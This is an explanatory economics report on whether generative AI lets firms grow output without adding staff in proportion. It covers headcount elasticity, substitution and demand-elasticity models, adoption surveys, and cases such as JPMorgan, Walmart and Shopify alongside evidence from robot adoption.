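# Can firms grow output with AI without adding staff in proportion?

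## How output, headcount and productivity fit together in a firm

Firms that grow usually take on more people. Generative artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that produces text, computer code or images on request, may weaken that link, because employees who use it can often do more in the same hours. A firm whose staff become more productive can cut jobs, stop hiring, or keep hiring and produce more, and economists and managers disagree about which to expect. Some think firms will grow with few or no new hires. Others think more productive firms will win more business and need more people to handle it. A more sceptical group doubts that doing single tasks faster raises a firm's output by much, because slower steps and the work of managing people limit output.

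The question here is how fast headcount grows relative to output, which is separate from whether AI destroys jobs. A firm that doubles its sales and increases its staff by 10% has destroyed no jobs, but its growth has created far fewer than the same growth once did.

### Output, headcount and the ratio between them

Headcount means the people a firm employs directly, leaving out contractors and the staff of outside suppliers. Output means what the firm produces. Few firms report physical quantities, so analysts mostly use revenue, or gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods and services sold. For any firm, by definition,

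output = headcount × output per head.

If output grows at rate g, headcount at rate h and output per head at rate p, then (1 + g) = (1 + h)(1 + p). For small rates, this is roughly g = h + p. A firm that raises output by 5% with 2% more people has raised output per head by about 3%.

The headcount elasticity is h divided by g, the percentage growth in headcount that goes with one per cent growth in output. Take a firm with 1,000 employees and $200 million of revenue that grows by 20%, to $240 million:

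| Headcount elasticity | Employees after growth | Revenue per employee | Change in revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | $200,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | about $218,000 | +9.1% |
| 0 | 1,000 | $240,000 | +20% |

A negative elasticity means that the firm grew while its staff shrank. The ratio is useless when output hardly changes, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any result. It also does not identify causes. Many firms had elasticities well below 1 before generative AI existed, because a firm does not need to double its head office or its software when its sales double. Evidence about AI therefore has to come from a change in the elasticity, measured against the firm's own past or against similar firms that did not use AI.

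### From a faster task to spare capacity

AI speeds up tasks, and a job contains many tasks. Suppose AI saves 30% of the time on tasks that fill 40% of the working week. In a 40-hour week, it cuts the time spent on those tasks from 16 hours to 11.2. This saves 4.8 hours, or 12% of the week (0.30 × 0.40). The same workload now takes 88% of the original hours, so the same person could do 1/0.88 = 1.136 times as much, a 13.6% rise in capacity.

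This calculation is generous because it assumes that the 30% already allows for time spent checking and correcting the AI's work, and that no bottleneck elsewhere in the firm holds up the extra work. Even if AI did those 16 hours of work instantly, the other 24 would remain, so capacity could rise by two thirds at most.

How much hiring such a gain can replace depends on how fast the firm is growing. If every employee becomes 13.6% more productive and the firm uses all of that gain, a firm growing by 20% needs only 5.6% more people, an elasticity of 0.28. A firm growing by 5% could manage with 7.6% fewer people. But the gain raises productivity only once. If the first firm grows by another 20% the next year with the same tools used in the same way, it will need 20% more people. Keeping the elasticity low for years requires new task gains each year, and a single year of growth with flat headcount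 is not enough to show that a firm can keep making them.

The best-known workplace measurement of a task gain from AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large business-software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant suggested replies in real time, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour, so each resolved issue took about 13% less of their time. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

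That assistant ran on an early model from OpenAI's GPT family, and the 15% figure measures only its effect in one kind of job. Current systems are much more capable. The study also doesn't show the effect on headcount, because the researchers had no data on wages, the skills of new hires or the company's overall demand for labour. They thought the company might hire more novices, since novices could now do more, or might look for AI to replace them.

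### What a firm can do with the time

A firm must act on freed hours to benefit financially from them. The most visible option is to dismiss people. In the example above, 12% of hours corresponds to 120 jobs out of 1,000. A less visible option is attrition, or not replacing those who leave. If 12% of staff leave each year, attrition reduces headcount to the same level within twelve months without appearing in layoff figures. A growing firm can also avoid creating posts that it would otherwise have advertised. Small businesses seem to favour these less visible options. According to PYMNTS's *60% of Small Business AI Users Do More Without Adding Staff* (2026), skipped full-time hires exceeded layoffs among them by 9.7 percentage points.

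The firm can also keep all its staff and produce more, provided customers will buy more. Or it can use the gain to improve quality, sometimes without planning to. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which gave a random group of its human chat agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Chats became shorter and customers rated them more highly, while the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. The higher ratings benefit Alibaba but do not increase the number of chats handled. Among the best agents, however, ratings fell and more customers came back, and each return visit uses up some of the time saved.

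A firm can also use a productivity gain to raise pay, which changes its costs but not its headcount or output. Finally, the gain may become slack. If five people each save an hour a day, the firm still needs all five unless someone reorganises their work, and the saved hours may go on longer breaks, extra checking or nothing in particular.

Survey answers are consistent with a good deal of slack. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. In US Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26, collected in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and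 the rest saw no change. But executives would give the same answers if firms took the gains from AI as better quality or higher pay, or if the gains were too small to notice.

### Where revenue per employee misleads

Revenue per employee, the usual stand-in for output per head, can rise without any change in how people work. If the firm with 1,000 employees transfers its 200 support staff to a contractor, it keeps its $200 million of revenue with 800 people, and revenue per employee rises from $200,000 to $250,000. Outsourcing is common in the jobs where AI has had the most effect. The support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues included subcontractors' staff, and the Swedish payments company Klarna has outsourced much of its customer service. When AI replaces outsourced workers, the client firm's headcount does not change.

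Selling a division can have as large an effect. If 400 of the 1,000 employees work in a unit that brings in $40 million, selling that unit raises revenue per employee by a third. Price increases also raise the ratio, so a comparison over several years has to adjust for inflation. Using gross profit instead of revenue corrects for some outsourcing, because payments to contractors often count as direct costs, but it doesn't correct for price increases.

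AI spending can also distort revenue per employee. A firm that replaces $10 million of wages with $10 million of AI bills has fewer employees and higher revenue per employee, but its output costs as much as before. Most firms still spend too little on AI for this to matter. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used payment records from Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and bills, and found that the median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026. Businesses in the top 10% spent $801, and those in the top 1% spent a median of $10,200, or about $122,000 per employee over a year, which is as much as many salaries. For firms that spend this much, revenue per employee is a poor guide to costs unless it is reported with the AI bill.

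The opposite error can occur when a firm cuts labour that its headcount does not include. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, cite earlier work by Stevens on firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers. After ChatGPT appeared, those firms adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending, adding about three cents of AI spending for each dollar cut. Their labour costs fell, but their headcount did not reflect this because it had never included freelancers.

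Comparisons between firms need particular care because financial companies earn far more per employee than labour-intensive ones, whatever tools they use. For young private companies, even basic figures sometimes have to be estimated. Reports of the AI developer Anthropic's revenue are newer than reports of its headcount, so Epoch AI, a research group, estimates its current headcount by assuming that it kept growing at its recent pace.

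### How many firms use AI, and how much

To compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, researchers must first identify which firms use it, and estimates of AI adoption for the same months differ by a factor of about four. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares the Census Bureau's figure of about 18% of US firms at the end of 2025 with 78% from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. Yotzov and colleagues estimated 69% across their four countries.

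Allen thinks the biggest reason the Census and Atlanta figures differ is that they weight firms differently. The Census figure gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a bank, and about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms but account for 56% of employment, and they use AI the most. The Atlanta figure weights firms by employment, so it measures the share of the workforce whose employer uses AI somewhere in the business.

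Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's own answers this way and reached 32%, which leaves 46 of the 60 percentage points unexplained. Some of the rest probably comes from the Bureau's question, which covers only the previous two weeks and which respondents may take to mean substantial use. Some may come from differences in who answers, because executives may know more about their firms or may feel pressure to report that they use AI. A survey of workers suggests that the Census figure is too low. About 41% of the workforce said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, which is hard to reconcile with only 32% working at firms that use AI, unless many firms do not know about or do not count their staff's use.

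The survey question has also changed. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. It then asked about any business function, and the figure rose to about 18% almost at once, mostly because of the new question rather than any change in firms. Under the broader wording the share reached 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Because of an executive order, the Bureau then asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead, with a note that this used to be called AI, according to Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new wording seems to have made little difference, as the share was 25.0% in the survey covering the two weeks to 1 November. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged about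 41% over the six surveys before the switch to "SI".

Payment records give a figure in between. By Kharazian's count, 56.8% of the businesses that use Ramp paid for an AI product in October 2026. According to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), such records leave out free tools and AI built into other software. The post wrongly describes the Ramp figure as a share of "all businesses", although it covers only Ramp's customers, who lean towards technology and office work. At the top end, nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey in May and June 2026 reported regular AI use at their organisations. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that more than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

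AI's effect on headcount depends more on how much a firm uses it than on whether the firm uses it at all. Among the firms that the Census Bureau counts as users, 57% had AI in three or fewer business functions. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues questioned used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. An hour with AI can replace several hours of other work, but 1.5 hours is probably still far short of what would be needed to cover the 16 hours of affected tasks in the example above. Use within firms is growing fast. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI's product for large organisations generated, and found a sevenfold rise between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from firms that already had the product at the start, and adoption rates don't measure that half.

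By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, can often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most business use still seems to start with an employee at a desk. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Some of this use could still be unsupervised, since an agent that answers customers would also be busiest on weekdays, but if agents were writing software around the clock, Sunday's share would probably be higher.

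## The view that AI lets firms grow without hiring

People who expect firms to grow without hiring see employees using AI as an early stage of its adoption. They think that once AI can complete a piece of work for less than a person costs, a growing firm will meet new orders by buying more computing power instead of adding staff.

### When AI costs less than a new hire

In the simplest version of the argument, people and AI are perfect substitutes, meaning that either can do any unit of the work equally well. Suppose a firm has L employees who each complete a units of work a year, and it also buys M units of work from AI. Its output is

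Q = aL + M.

If an employee costs *w* per year and completes *a* units of work in that time, each unit costs *w/a*. Let *c* be the cost of a unit of AI work, including the time people spend checking it. Whenever *c* is below *w/a*, the firm saves money by meeting all its extra demand with AI. For example, a support agent who costs $60,000 a year and resolves 10,000 queries costs $6 per query. If AI resolves them for $2 each, another 100,000 queries cost $200,000 with AI and $600,000 with ten new agents. The firm therefore uses AI for the extra queries, and its headcount elasticity is 0.

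AI should displace new posts before existing ones. Taken literally, this model predicts layoffs as well as a hiring freeze, because AI at $2 is also cheaper than the agents the firm already employs. But the firm has already paid to recruit and train those agents, and if it dismissed them it would have to pay severance and would lose goodwill. To fill a new post, it would still have to pay for recruitment and training.

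### How far AI can replace people

Few jobs consist entirely of work that AI can do. Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of AI work to human work rises when the price of AI falls by one per cent relative to wages. For perfect substitutes it is infinite. It is zero when the two only work in fixed proportions, as when a lawyer has to read and sign every contract that AI drafts. A standard formula covers the whole range:

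Q = (½Lʳ + ½Mʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

Here L and M are the amounts of human and AI work, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and the equal weights are only for simplicity. The table shows output when a firm keeps human work fixed at 100 units and buys more and more AI:

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 units of AI | 400 units | 900 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 100 | 250 | 500 | 5,050 |
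| 2 | 100 | 225 | 400 | 3,025 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 160 | 180 | 198 |

With an elasticity above 1, AI alone can carry growth for as long as the firm can pay for it. Below 1, people remain the limit. In the bottom row output never reaches 200, however much AI the firm buys, and the only way past that ceiling is to hire. (At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase in AI raises output only tenfold.)

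The worker in the earlier example, with 24 hours a week of tasks that AI could not do, faced this kind of ceiling and could raise output by at most two thirds. Optimists reply that the 24 hours will shrink. If AI learned enough of the remaining tasks to leave only 4 hours of human work, the same person could produce ten times as much as without AI. Because the ceiling depends heavily on the last few tasks, an elasticity measured with one generation of AI may be badly wrong for the next. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about whether AI will learn to do those last tasks.

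### Why no layoffs are needed

A firm that grows by 15% a year needs 15% more output per head to keep its headcount flat. If 10% of its staff also leave each year and it replaces none of them, the remaining 90% have to produce 115% of the old output, which is about 28% more per head (1.15/0.90 ≈ 1.28). A firm that grows by 5% a year needs 5% more output per head to keep its headcount flat, or about 17% more if it loses the same 10% of its staff and replaces none of them.

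These requirements compound each year. A firm that grows 15% a year for five years with flat headcount has to double its output per head. If 10% of its staff also leave each year and aren't replaced, output per head has to double in less than three years, by which time the firm has lost about a quarter of its staff without dismissing anyone.

Attrition of 10% is realistic for a large employer. Enterprise DNA, a data-training business, gives about that figure for the US bank JPMorgan Chase. It also reports that each of the bank's operations staff handles 6% more accounts and that its software engineers are 10% more efficient. Gains of that size could let those departments grow output by 6% to 10% with the same number of staff, but that is well short of 28%.

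The people who leave through attrition are also not necessarily those whose work AI can do, so the firm has to retrain others and move them into the gaps. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, describes this as the bank's normal practice. "We always redeploy", he said in an interview covered in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Headcount Steady Despite AI* (2025).

### Copying workers, managers included

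New recruits also take months or years to acquire a firm's skills and context. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), argues that AI will remove this delay because a firm can copy software. He is describing a future with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do basically anything a person can. Google can't find a million engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most admired. If an AI system reached that standard, Google could run a million copies, each with the same skill, judgment and unwritten know-how.

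Copying also spreads the cost of training an AI worker across every copy. If training each recruit costs $50,000, training 1,000 of them costs $50 million. If training one AI worker costs $5 million, that comes to $5,000 a copy for 1,000 copies and $500 for 10,000, plus the cost of running them. It would therefore be worth giving AI workers far more training than any firm gives its people. Patel extends the argument to teams, since a firm could copy a group that works well together and assign the copies to many projects at once.

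Patel's boldest claim is that AI could take over management. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee some 200,000 employees, so the information he gets is filtered through layers of people. An AI version of Pichai would be limited only by the number of chips available to run it, and Patel imagines copies replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. A central model would absorb what the copies learned and pass it on to new ones. If this worked, a firm could grow without adding management layers, and it would no longer have to hire people for any group of tasks.

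Patel says he is "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Patel has disclosed that he is an investor in Mechanize.

Part of the argument already applies, because a firm with one AI agent that answers customers well can run a thousand more with the same instructions and documents. But the copies know only what someone has written down for them, and they all repeat the original's mistakes. Patel shows why adding AI workers would be cheap once one of them could do the whole job, but not how soon that will be true of most jobs. An essay by Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and the investor Roelof Botha argues for having AI take over coordination in firms today.

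### What large employers have said

Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, has made one of the clearest statements of this view. In September 2025 it said it expected headcount to stay flat for three years while roles changed (Coacci, 2025). John Furner, who has since become chief executive, expected "roughly the same number of people" in two to five years (Fortune, 2026).

Walmart's results look like growth without hiring. Its revenue rose 4.7%, from $681 billion to $713 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, and it reported about 2.1 million staff for both that year and the year before (Walmart, 2026). But "about 2.1 million" could mean anything from 2.05 to 2.15 million, so Walmart could have added nearly 100,000 people, or almost 5%, without changing the published number. The figures are therefore compatible with an elasticity of headcount with respect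 to revenue of either 0 or about 1.

Walmart's target is also fairly easy to meet. Revenue in its latest quarter was 5.2% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart reports $188.8 billion revenue in third quarter* (2026). If price rises accounted for three percentage points of that, each employee would need to handle only about 2% more goods a year, which warehouse automation might achieve without generative AI. By July 2026 the company had become more cautious, writing that it seemed "too early to make predictions" about AI's effect on jobs (Walmart, 2026).

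JPMorgan publishes exact headcounts, which makes it a better test. In May 2025 its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, told investors that the bank was asking managers to "resist head count growth where possible", Quartz reported. He expected AI to help reduce staff by 10% in areas such as account services and fraud. Dimon said that November that total headcount would probably hold steady or rise. The table combines revenue from JPMorgan Chase's *Financial Highlights* with year-end headcounts from JPMorgan Chase's annual results, and takes the 2026 figures from JPMorgan Chase's *Form 10-Q* (2026):

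| Period | Revenue growth | Headcount growth | Headcount elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 15.4% | 2.8% | 0.18 |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 18.8% | 1.1% | 0.06 |
| The same, without $5.6 billion of investment gains | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.09 |

The bank had 320,560 employees in June 2026, so it has grown with nearly flat headcount. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to AI. Trading revenue rose by 27% and accounts for more than two fifths of the revenue increase, excluding investment gains. A trading desk can earn far more in a busy market with the same people and software.

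JPMorgan's mix of jobs fits the substitution argument better than its total headcount does. Business Today (2026) reported that operations staff fell by 4% over a year and support staff by 2%, while staff who deal with clients or bring in revenue rose by 4%. One would expect this if AI replaced people easily in processing work but poorly in work with clients. JPMorgan's headcount therefore stays steady only if some departments shrink fast enough to offset hiring in others.

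Dimon's forecasts for staff have become gloomier. By May 2026, the Miami Herald reported, he was saying that AI would eventually reduce the bank's jobs. In July he said it had already eliminated 30% to 40% of jobs in some divisions, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*. Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo was blunter, saying in December 2025 that he expected his bank to have fewer employees in 2026.

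Yet JPMorgan leaves much of the time its staff say they save out of its headcount plans. According to a transcript published by JPMorgan Chase, Dimon told investors that 150,000 employees used the bank's internal AI system every week and thought it saved them four hours a week. That would equal the work of 15,000 full-time employees, assuming a 40-hour week. He called the benefit too vague to count and said the bank did not see those hours as reduced headcount.

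In a March 2025 memo, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, told teams to show why AI could not do a job before they asked for more people (Fortune, 2025). Shopify had more than 8,000 employees when he made the memo public (Fortune, 2025). EMARKETER's *Shopify sets AI use as core expectation for workers* interpreted the rule as a way to keep headcount flat, but the rule sets no such target, and a team with a good case can still hire. The memo shows how one growing company decides on new posts, but not how many posts the rule has prevented.

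### Why executives might favour this story

Executives have reasons to promise growth with a flat headcount whether or not AI makes it possible. Investors like the prospect of higher profit margins, and employees are relieved to hear that there will be no mass layoffs. Walmart's chairman, Greg Penner, told shareholders in April 2026 that investment in technology would "drive growth at a lower marginal cost". In June, Walmart executives assured thousands of staff that AI would enhance their jobs, a month after the company cut or moved about 1,000 corporate employees, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Tries to Assuage AI Worries as Tech-Related Layoffs Rise* (2026).

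AI is also a more flattering reason for a hiring slowdown than past over-hiring or weak sales. JPMorgan's workforce had grown by 23% in the five years before Barnum asked managers to limit hiring, and the bank might have slowed down anyway after growing so quickly. Outsiders can check its total headcount every quarter but can't easily check how many jobs AI eliminated within a division, so claims about those jobs deserve less weight than the filed numbers. Still, some of what these executives say doesn't serve their interests with investors. Dimon, for example, has told investors that the bank's gains from AI go largely to customers.

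### Whether AI bills cancel the saving

A firm that uses AI to grow without hiring saves no money if its AI spending rises by as much as the wages it avoids. For example, a firm with 1,000 employees might grow by 15% without hiring the 150 people it would otherwise have hired at $100,000 a year each. It would avoid $15 million a year in wages, but would only break even if it spent $15,000 a year on AI per existing employee, or $1,250 a month.

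In the payment records that Kharazian analysed, the typical business spends a tiny fraction of that, and only the heaviest spenders exceed it. For nearly all firms, AI bills are too small to cancel savings on this scale. But these firms may also be buying too little AI to do the work of 150 people, in which case they save little to begin with. A firm with 1,000 staff that spent at the typical rate of the top 1% would pay about $122 million a year. At $100,000 a head, it would need AI to do the work of more than 1,200 extra people to break even.

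Staff have so far added more to JPMorgan's costs than AI tokens have. Barnum said in July that the bank's spending on tokens was trivial and would remain so through the end of 2026, but that the bank expected it to accelerate, The Next Web reported. Spending on technology, communications and equipment already grew faster than compensation in 2025, by 12% compared with 6%, according to eFinancialCareers. In the third quarter of 2026 total expenses rose by 12% and revenue by 8%. The main causes of the rise in expenses were higher business volumes, wage inflation and the hiring of client-facing staff, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

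A firm that pays computing suppliers instead of employees still grows without hiring, so high AI bills would not by themselves refute the claim about headcount. But they would reduce the firm's financial incentive to grow this way, and competition reduces it too. Dimon says banks have to keep investing in AI to match their rivals, and that the savings go to customers instead of adding to profit margins.

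## The view that more productive firms hire more people

If competition forces firms to pass AI's savings on to customers, as Dimon expects in banking, prices fall and customers buy more. A firm may then need more staff, even though each employee does more. Economists call this extra demand for labour the scale effect. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, gave a popular version of the argument in July 2025, when he told CNN that productivity gains lead to job losses only "if the world runs out of ideas", according to Fortune. Nvidia profits when firms buy AI, but economists without that interest have worked out when the argument holds.

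### How far prices have to move demand

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition from a very simple model. Labour is the only cost, and competition keeps the price equal to cost. Let A be output per employee as a multiple of its old level, so that a 30% gain makes A equal to 1.3. At an unchanged wage, the price falls to 1/A of its old level, here by 23%. How much more customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which sales volume rises when price falls by one per cent. If ε is constant, sales volume rises to A^ε times its old level. Each employee now produces A times as much, so

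new headcount ÷ old headcount = A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε − 1).

Headcount rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The table shows the effect of a 30% gain, first in this model and then for a firm where labour makes up only 60% of costs:

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold, labour the only cost | Headcount, labour the only cost | Headcount, labour 60% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +14% | −12% | −17% |
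| 1 | +30% | no change | −11% |
| 2 | +69% | +30% | +4% |
| 4 | +186% | +120% | +40% |

The last column is closer to most real firms, which also pay for rent, materials and software. If those costs per unit stay fixed, the price falls by only 14% (0.6/1.3 + 0.4 ≈ 0.86), and the elasticity at which headcount breaks even rises from 1 to about 1.8. For small productivity gains, headcount grows only if the elasticity of demand multiplied by labour's share of costs exceeds 1. This calculation may understate headcount where suppliers also use AI, because their prices could fall too. If a firm keeps part of the saving as profit, its price falls less and it needs fewer people than the calculation implies. A firm that left its price unchanged and sold no more than before would need 23% fewer people.

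Even with a strong scale effect, headcount grows more slowly than units sold. If the elasticity of demand is 2 and labour is the only cost, a 69% rise in units comes with a 30% rise in headcount, a headcount elasticity of 0.43. Measured against revenue instead of units, the elasticity is 1, because the price falls by as much as output per head rises. A firm can therefore become much more productive while its revenue per employee stays flat.

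### Taking business from rivals

A single firm usually faces more elastic demand than its industry does. An accountancy firm that cuts its fees attracts clients from other firms as well as people who had no accountant. If every firm cuts its fees, new clients can come only from people who had no accountant.

Suppose the elasticity is 4 for one firm acting alone and 0.5 for the whole industry, and labour is 60% of costs. The first firm to adopt AI cuts its price by 14% and hires 40% more people. Once all its rivals adopt it too, nobody has a price advantage, and the industry employs 17% fewer people than at the start. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar "Red Queen" effect in a theoretical model, in which each firm expects to gain market share by automating faster than its rivals, but the gains cancel out when they all do it.

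The best evidence that more productive firms hire more people comes from industrial robots. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, in *Competing with Robots*, tracked 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015, including 598 that bought robots. Hours worked grew by 10.9% more at the buyers than at similar firms. But a rise of 10 percentage points in robot adoption among a firm's competitors went with a 2.5% fall in its own employment. Across a whole industry, a rise of 20 percentage points in adoption went with a 1.6% fall in employment. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, in *Robots and firms*, found job growth at Spanish firms that adopted robots and substantial job losses at those that did not. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, found the same pattern in the Netherlands.

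Firms that buy robots are often larger and more productive to begin with, so some of their growth might have happened anyway. The job losses at their competitors are harder to explain this way, and they limit what a study can show by comparing only adopters with non-adopters. If employment rises 10% at adopters and falls 10% at their rivals, the study will find a gap of 20 percentage points, although total employment may not have changed.

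### Growth through new products

Besides lowering prices, a firm can grow by using AI to develop new products, which may need as many people per dollar of sales as its existing ones.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, found that sales and employment both grew faster at companies that invested more in AI. They studied 1,052 listed US companies outside the technology sector and used job histories from résumés to measure AI investment as the rise in each company's share of AI-skilled employees between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation larger rise was associated with 19.5% more growth in sales and 18.1% more growth in employment. Sales per worker did not change significantly. Companies that invested more in AI also registered about 13% more trademarks and about 23% more patents on products, but no more patents on production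 processes, which suggests that they mainly used AI to develop products.

The extra growth came two to three years after the investment, and these companies had not been growing faster beforehand. Babina and colleagues also compared companies by their past hiring from universities strong in AI research, because that hiring made it easier to recruit AI specialists. They again found that more AI investment led to faster growth. But the smallest third of companies had no measurable gain.

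Physical output per worker could also have risen while sales per worker stayed flat, if prices had fallen. Babina and colleagues checked for this and found no change in markups, the gap between price and cost. This doesn't rule out a fall in prices, because a company that cuts its prices in line with its costs keeps the same markup. The patents and trademarks are better evidence for the new-product explanation.

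Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found something similar in France. They compared 232 firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that did not. Both sales and employment rose by about 5% after adoption, although AI used for administration went with slightly fewer jobs in occupations that AI could replace. Dividing the extra headcount by the extra output gives a rough headcount elasticity for each group of adopters:

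| Adopters | Extra output | Extra headcount | Headcount elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, Netherlands | 15% | 4% | 0.3 |
| Robots, Spain | 20–25% | 10% | 0.4–0.5 |
| Robots, France (value added and hours) | 20% | 11% | 0.5 |
| AI, United States, 2010–2018 | 19.5% | 18.1% | 0.9 |
| AI, France, 2017–2020 | about 5% | about 5% | about 1 |

Robots did work that people had been doing, and output grew two to four times as fast as headcount. The AI of the 2010s mostly made predictions from data, and headcount grew nearly as fast as sales. Generative AI can both help develop products and do the work of making and selling them, so headcount could follow either pattern.

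The AI results also differ from the robot results at industry level. US industries that invested more in AI had about 17% more growth in sales and 20% more in employment, so taking business from rivals within the industry did not cancel the gains. Those figures cover only listed companies. Census data that include private companies show a smaller increase, and neither source measures business taken from other industries. Aghion and two co-authors still see competition as the main danger, writing in Gulf Times that workers are more at risk from people at other firms using AI than from AI itself.

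Many firms also have a backlog of work that was never worth its cost. Suppose a software team knows of 100 improvements worth more than the $10,000 each costs to make. If a 30% productivity gain lowers the cost to about $7,700 and 150 improvements are now worth making, the firm needs 15% more developers (150/130 ≈ 1.15). If only 120 are worth making, it needs 8% fewer. A backlog therefore gives staff more to do, but the firm needs to hire only if the amount of work worth doing grows by more than productivity. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, similarly suggests that headcount grew by about 10% at heavy AI spenders because firms "can go do more things now".

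### Why textile jobs rose and then fell

Demand can respond strongly to lower prices for decades and then stop doing so. US textile makers began using power looms in 1814. Over the nineteenth century, by Bessen's figures, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the total labour needed to make the cloth more than tripled. Employment grew for over a century. But by 2011 US mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had 16,000 production workers, down from more than 300,000 in 1958. Imports explain part of the fall, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

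Bessen's explanation is that people value different uses of cloth differently. Someone will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, each price cut makes many more uses affordable. Once it is cheap, people already have nearly all the cloth they want, so further price cuts add little demand. Bessen's rough estimates of the elasticity of demand fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Under the labour-only formula, a 30% productivity gain would have raised cotton employment by about 35% at the 1810 elasticity and cut it by about 23% at the 1995 elasticity.

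Whether firms that use AI hire more people depends largely on how much unmet demand there is for the services it makes cheaper. An April 2026 article in Fortune discussed whether cheaper legal memos, financial models and consulting presentations would bring in new clients, or whether firms would produce the same ones with fewer people. It noted that accounting software had eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew. In a contrasting example from Bessen, software that searches legal documents for evidence automated a task that paralegals did, yet paralegal employment rose as the market for such searches boomed.

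In software, demand seems to be far from satisfied. Bessen (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that output per US developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades. Real software output has been growing faster, at about 9.3% a year, and the US has over 400,000 more developers than when ChatGPT appeared. Bessen calls the recent productivity figures only suggestive because they cover so few years. Growth in coding-heavy occupations has slowed somewhat but remains positive, according to the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

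### New kinds of work

New technology also creates jobs that nobody could have listed beforehand. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about six in ten US workers in 2018 had job titles that had appeared since 1940. That change took 78 years, and titles added between 2000 and 2018 accounted for only about 10% of work in 2018.

Much of the growth in jobs also happens at new firms. Esposito and Zhang, researchers at the company micro1, found that between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, newly founded US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms lost nearly a million. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all employees. New firms can therefore keep total employment growing even if established firms produce more with the same staff. The history of new work is a better argument against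 predictions of mass unemployment than against the claim that established firms can grow without hiring.

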